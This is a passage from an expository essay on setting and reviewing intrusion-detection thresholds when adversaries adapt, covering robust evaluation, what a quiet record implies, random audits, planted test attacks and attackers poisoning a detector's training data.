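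For the robust evaluation, they set β at 10% and α at 1/10,000, and assumed the attack rate would not exceed the estimate. They then applied the thresholds to three other weeks, which represented normal operation. The table gives costs per execution, some of them calculated from the published figures.

| Threshold | Attacks caught in evaluation | False alarms in evaluation | Expected cost | Worst-case cost | Cost in operation |
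|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 399 (ordinary choice) | 13 of 13 | about 23 | 0.0283 | 0.052 | 0.0693 |
| 773 (robust choice) | 10 of 13 | 0 | 0.0314 | 0.052 | 0.0273 |

The ordinary choice had more than twice the cost predicted in the evaluation. The robust choice's cost stayed well below its predicted maximum of 0.0519.

Normal behaviour had changed, and ordinary programs such as grep and find set off alarms because they ran with long strings. A larger share of attacks also got past the detector. The attack rate in operation was only 7 in 100,000, less than half the estimate, so a higher attack rate was not the cause. At that rate, switching the detector off would have cost 850 × 7/100,000, or 0.0595, which is less than the cost of using the threshold of 399.

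The experiment is weaker support for robust evaluation than these costs suggest. In the worst case, the two thresholds cost almost the same, and 773 costs less only if β is above about 9.8%. Had Cárdenas and colleagues assumed 5% instead of 10%, the robust method would also have chosen 399. (The value of α doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same cost to both thresholds.) The ordinary method would have chosen 773 if the estimated base rate had been below about 1.4 in 10,000, as the rate in operation was. A better forecast of the attack rate would therefore have worked just as well here.

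The paper gives α as both 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, but only 1/10,000 produces the worst-case cost of 0.0519. It also gives the robust threshold as 799 in one place and 773 in another, and 773 fits the calculation.

Nobody in the experiment was reacting to the detector. Cárdenas and colleagues used two weeks in which the detector did well as the evaluation period, and the weeks they treated as "operation" were recorded earlier. They present the experiment as an illustration of their method and acknowledge that other researchers have criticised the data.

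The best-known criticism is McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). The testers had generated the harmless traffic artificially, and McHugh found no evidence that they had checked whether it would cause false alarms at a realistic rate. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic, with 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. McHugh concentrated on the network recordings and did not examine in detail the system logs that Cárdenas and colleagues used, so some of his objections may not apply to their experiment.

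Thirteen attacks are also too few to measure a detection probability well. A detector that catches 80% of attacks in the long run would catch all 13 about 5% of the time. Catching 10 of 13 is consistent with a true detection rate from 46% to 95%, even if the attacks are independent, which variants of the same exploit are not. Cárdenas and colleagues say that tests of intrusion detectors usually include too few attacks for reliable error bars, and that even reliable error bars would describe average performance rather than the worst case.

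The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as an event. Cárdenas and colleagues counted every program execution, whereas an earlier study had counted only executions of the four attacked programs. Their simple detector therefore appeared to have a lower false alarm rate than the earlier study's more sophisticated one, although it raised more false alarms.

### Why a clean record says little

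Once a rule is in use, most of the new data consist of periods in which nothing seemed to happen. Suppose the defender in the running example watches 10,000 events, investigates every alarm and finds no attack. If a share q of events are attacks, the chance of such a record is

(1 − q · P_D)^10,000.

The probability that she detects no attacks falls to 5% when q · P_D is about 3/10,000, so she can be 95% confident only that q is below 3/(10,000 · P_D). At the cut-off of 3.30, where P_D is 9.6%, this limit is 0.3%, or about 31 times her prior. Her clean record is consistent with her having missed about 30 attacks.

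| Cut-off | Attacks caught | Upper limit on the attack rate after 10,000 events without a detection | Events without a detection needed to show a rate below 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 50% | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| 3.30 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 310,000 |
| 4.45 | 0.7% | 4.2% | 4.2 million |

A low prior is harder to test because it leads the defender to raise the cut-off. She then detects fewer attacks, which appears to confirm the prior.

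Earlier, a defender lowered her estimate from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 after 9,000 quiet events, treating each one as certainly harmless. To allow for missed attacks, she should count each quiet event as only a fraction P_D of an event. The same change would then take about 57,000 quiet events, because quiet events become less informative each time she raises the cut-off.

Even a correctly calculated limit applies only to what adversaries did under the old rule. That rule may have deterred attacks that adversaries would attempt under a higher cut-off.

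### Checking events that raise no alarm

One remedy is to investigate some events at random, however harmless they look. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, does this with about 15,000 tax returns a year, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It selects the returns randomly from groups based on income and claimed credits, and examines each almost line by line. Its other audits target suspicious returns and cover only specific issues. The IRS does not use them to estimate how much income individuals fail to report, or to train the main model that scores returns for risk.

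Random audits are expensive, and many are of people who paid what they owed. Henderson and colleagues therefore tested whether one set of audits could both collect money and measure non-compliance. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment collected a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate of overall non-compliance. Adding a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

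One method for choosing which tax returns to audit favours risky returns but still gives every return a known chance of selection. Dividing each result by that chance makes the estimate correct on average. The method brought in about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more.

The defender in the running example could do something similar by investigating every event that scores above 3.30, 10% of those between 2.00 and 3.30, and 1% of the rest. She would then count each attack found in the middle group as 10 and each one found in the lowest group as 100. If a million events include 100 attacks, about 10 fall in the top group, 40 in the middle and 50 in the lowest. She will find about 10, 4 and 0.5 of them on average, which gives the correct total of 100 after weighting. In a single period, though, finding one attack in the lowest group instead of none raises her estimate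 by 100. She needs about 12,500 investigations instead of fewer than 500, but the share of attacks she catches also rises from 9.6% to 14%.

Measuring a very low attack rate with random investigations takes a lot of them. If a full investigation always exposes an attack, 1,000 random investigations that find nothing set about the same limit as watching 10,000 events at a cut-off of 3.30, which requires only about five investigations. To show that the rate is below 1/10,000, the defender would need 30,000 random investigations that find nothing. However, the limit based on alarms is only as reliable as the estimate of P_D, whereas a random investigation can expose a kind of attack that the detector never flags. Even full investigations can miss some attacks. The IRS, for example, adjusts its figures for underreporting that auditors have trouble finding.

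The defender can measure P_D directly by planting attacks. Like the test images in baggage screening, these should go through the whole process, including review by staff who don't know which alarms are tests. If she plants 100 attacks and catches 10, P_D is probably between 5% and 18%. She can then estimate the number of real attacks by dividing the number she detected by P_D. Five real detections in a year would suggest about 50 attacks. The uncertainty in P_D alone gives a range of roughly 30 to 100, and chance variation in the five detections widens it further.

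Planted attacks can also help set β for a robust evaluation. Cárdenas and colleagues admit that such limits are hard to estimate, and suggest altering known exploits to see whether a detector still catches them. If a detector catches 95% of the originals and 80% of the altered versions, β should be at least 16%. It may need to be higher, because a real attacker can use methods the testers haven't thought of.

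### When the adversary supplies the data

A defender who updates her rule from experience gives the adversary a way to change it. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* studies attackers who add harmless-looking samples until what the detector classifies as normal has shifted enough to include the real attack. It proposes measuring how far to trust a detector by estimating how many such samples an attacker would need.

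That number depends on how much of the data the adversary controls. Suppose the defender moves her cut-off up or down with the average score of recent events from all sources. If the adversary produces one event in 20, each scoring 2, he raises the average by only 0.1. This moves the cut-off from 3.30 to 3.40 and lowers the detection probability from 9.6% to 8.1%.

Records of real attacks can also mislead the defender. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha) considers a defender who studies past attacks to learn how carefully attackers choose their targets. In her model, the probability that they attack a target is proportional to e^(λu), where u is their expected payoff from attacking it. If λ is zero, they choose at random, and if it is large, they nearly always choose the best target. One fully rational attacker among them attacks low-payoff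 targets while she is learning, so that she will defend the wrong places later.

A little deception can be enough. Suppose two targets are worth 1 and 0 to the attackers, and λ is 2. Of 50 honest attacks (those not meant to mislead the defender), about 44 will be on the better target. If the deceiver adds 10 attacks on the poorer one, the counts become 44 and 16, and the defender estimates λ at ln(44/16), or about 1, which is half the true value.

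She can protect herself by working backwards to a range for λ. If she knows that up to 10 of the 60 attacks may be deceptive, the honest counts could be anything from 34 and 16 to 44 and 6, so λ lies between about 0.75 and 2. Butler and colleagues use a more refined method, calculating which deception would benefit the attacker most for each possible true value of λ. The defender then chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result across the range. In their simulated games, a defender who ignored the deception did much worse as the share of deceptive attacks grew, while one who allowed for it lost much less.

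The defender in these simulations knew what each target was worth to the attackers and what share of the attacks were deceptive. A real defender would have to estimate both. The deceiver also expected her to take the data at face value, but a deceiver who anticipated her correction might choose a different deception.

Simple controls on updating can also help. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends freezing updates when the baseline drifts unusually and having an analyst approve any large change. It suggests, for example, issuing a warning when an important feature shifts by more than 20%. That threshold would catch a sudden change more easily than a slow one, so the defender should also compare the current baseline with one from a year ago.

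### A review procedure

These precautions suggest a procedure for reviewing a rule that is already in use.

1. Recalculate the adversary's best reply before every change of threshold. Suppose a manager wants to raise the cut-off from 1.99 to 2.50 after a year without attacks. If attacks stay at zero, this reduces the loss from false alarms from 0.023 to 0.006 per event. But the detection probability falls to 31%, so the adversary now gains 0.38 on average by attacking. If he can attack in one event in 1,000, the total loss rises to about 0.075.
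2. Set a minimum detection probability that a quiet record cannot lower. In the running example, the deterrence condition gives a minimum of 50%. A defender who doesn't know the adversary's payoffs can base it on the largest loss she could bear. *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS* takes a similar approach to machinery under computer control. In a chemical reactor, keeping the detector's threshold below 1.8 prevented undetected attacks from raising the pressure beyond safe levels.
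3. Test whether the rule still meets the minimum. To be 95% confident that she catches more than half of all attacks, the defender must catch at least 59 of 100 planted ones. If she falls short, she should lower the cut-off or improve the detector, even if the cut-off itself hasn't changed since the last review.
4. Estimate the attack rate from data that include random investigations, weighted by their chance of selection. Leave planted attacks out of the count.

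The minimum can still change for other reasons. If the penalty the adversary faces rises or a successful attack would do less damage than before, a lower minimum may be enough. Anyone who wants to lower the minimum should have to give a reason of this kind, and a long period without detections doesn't qualify.

Between reviews, the defender should watch for signs that the rule is failing. One sign is a threshold that rises after quiet periods, especially through many small adjustments that nobody reviews together. Another is a growing number of alarms that nobody examines, which lowers the detection probability even though the detector's settings have not changed.

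Predictable gaps are harder to notice because they produce no alarms. Staff may never investigate a certain type of event, or may always leave the night's alarms until morning. The defender can look for these gaps by checking when someone last investigated a low-scoring event of each type and at each time of day. If nobody has ever investigated a particular group of these events, she has no direct evidence that they are harmless.
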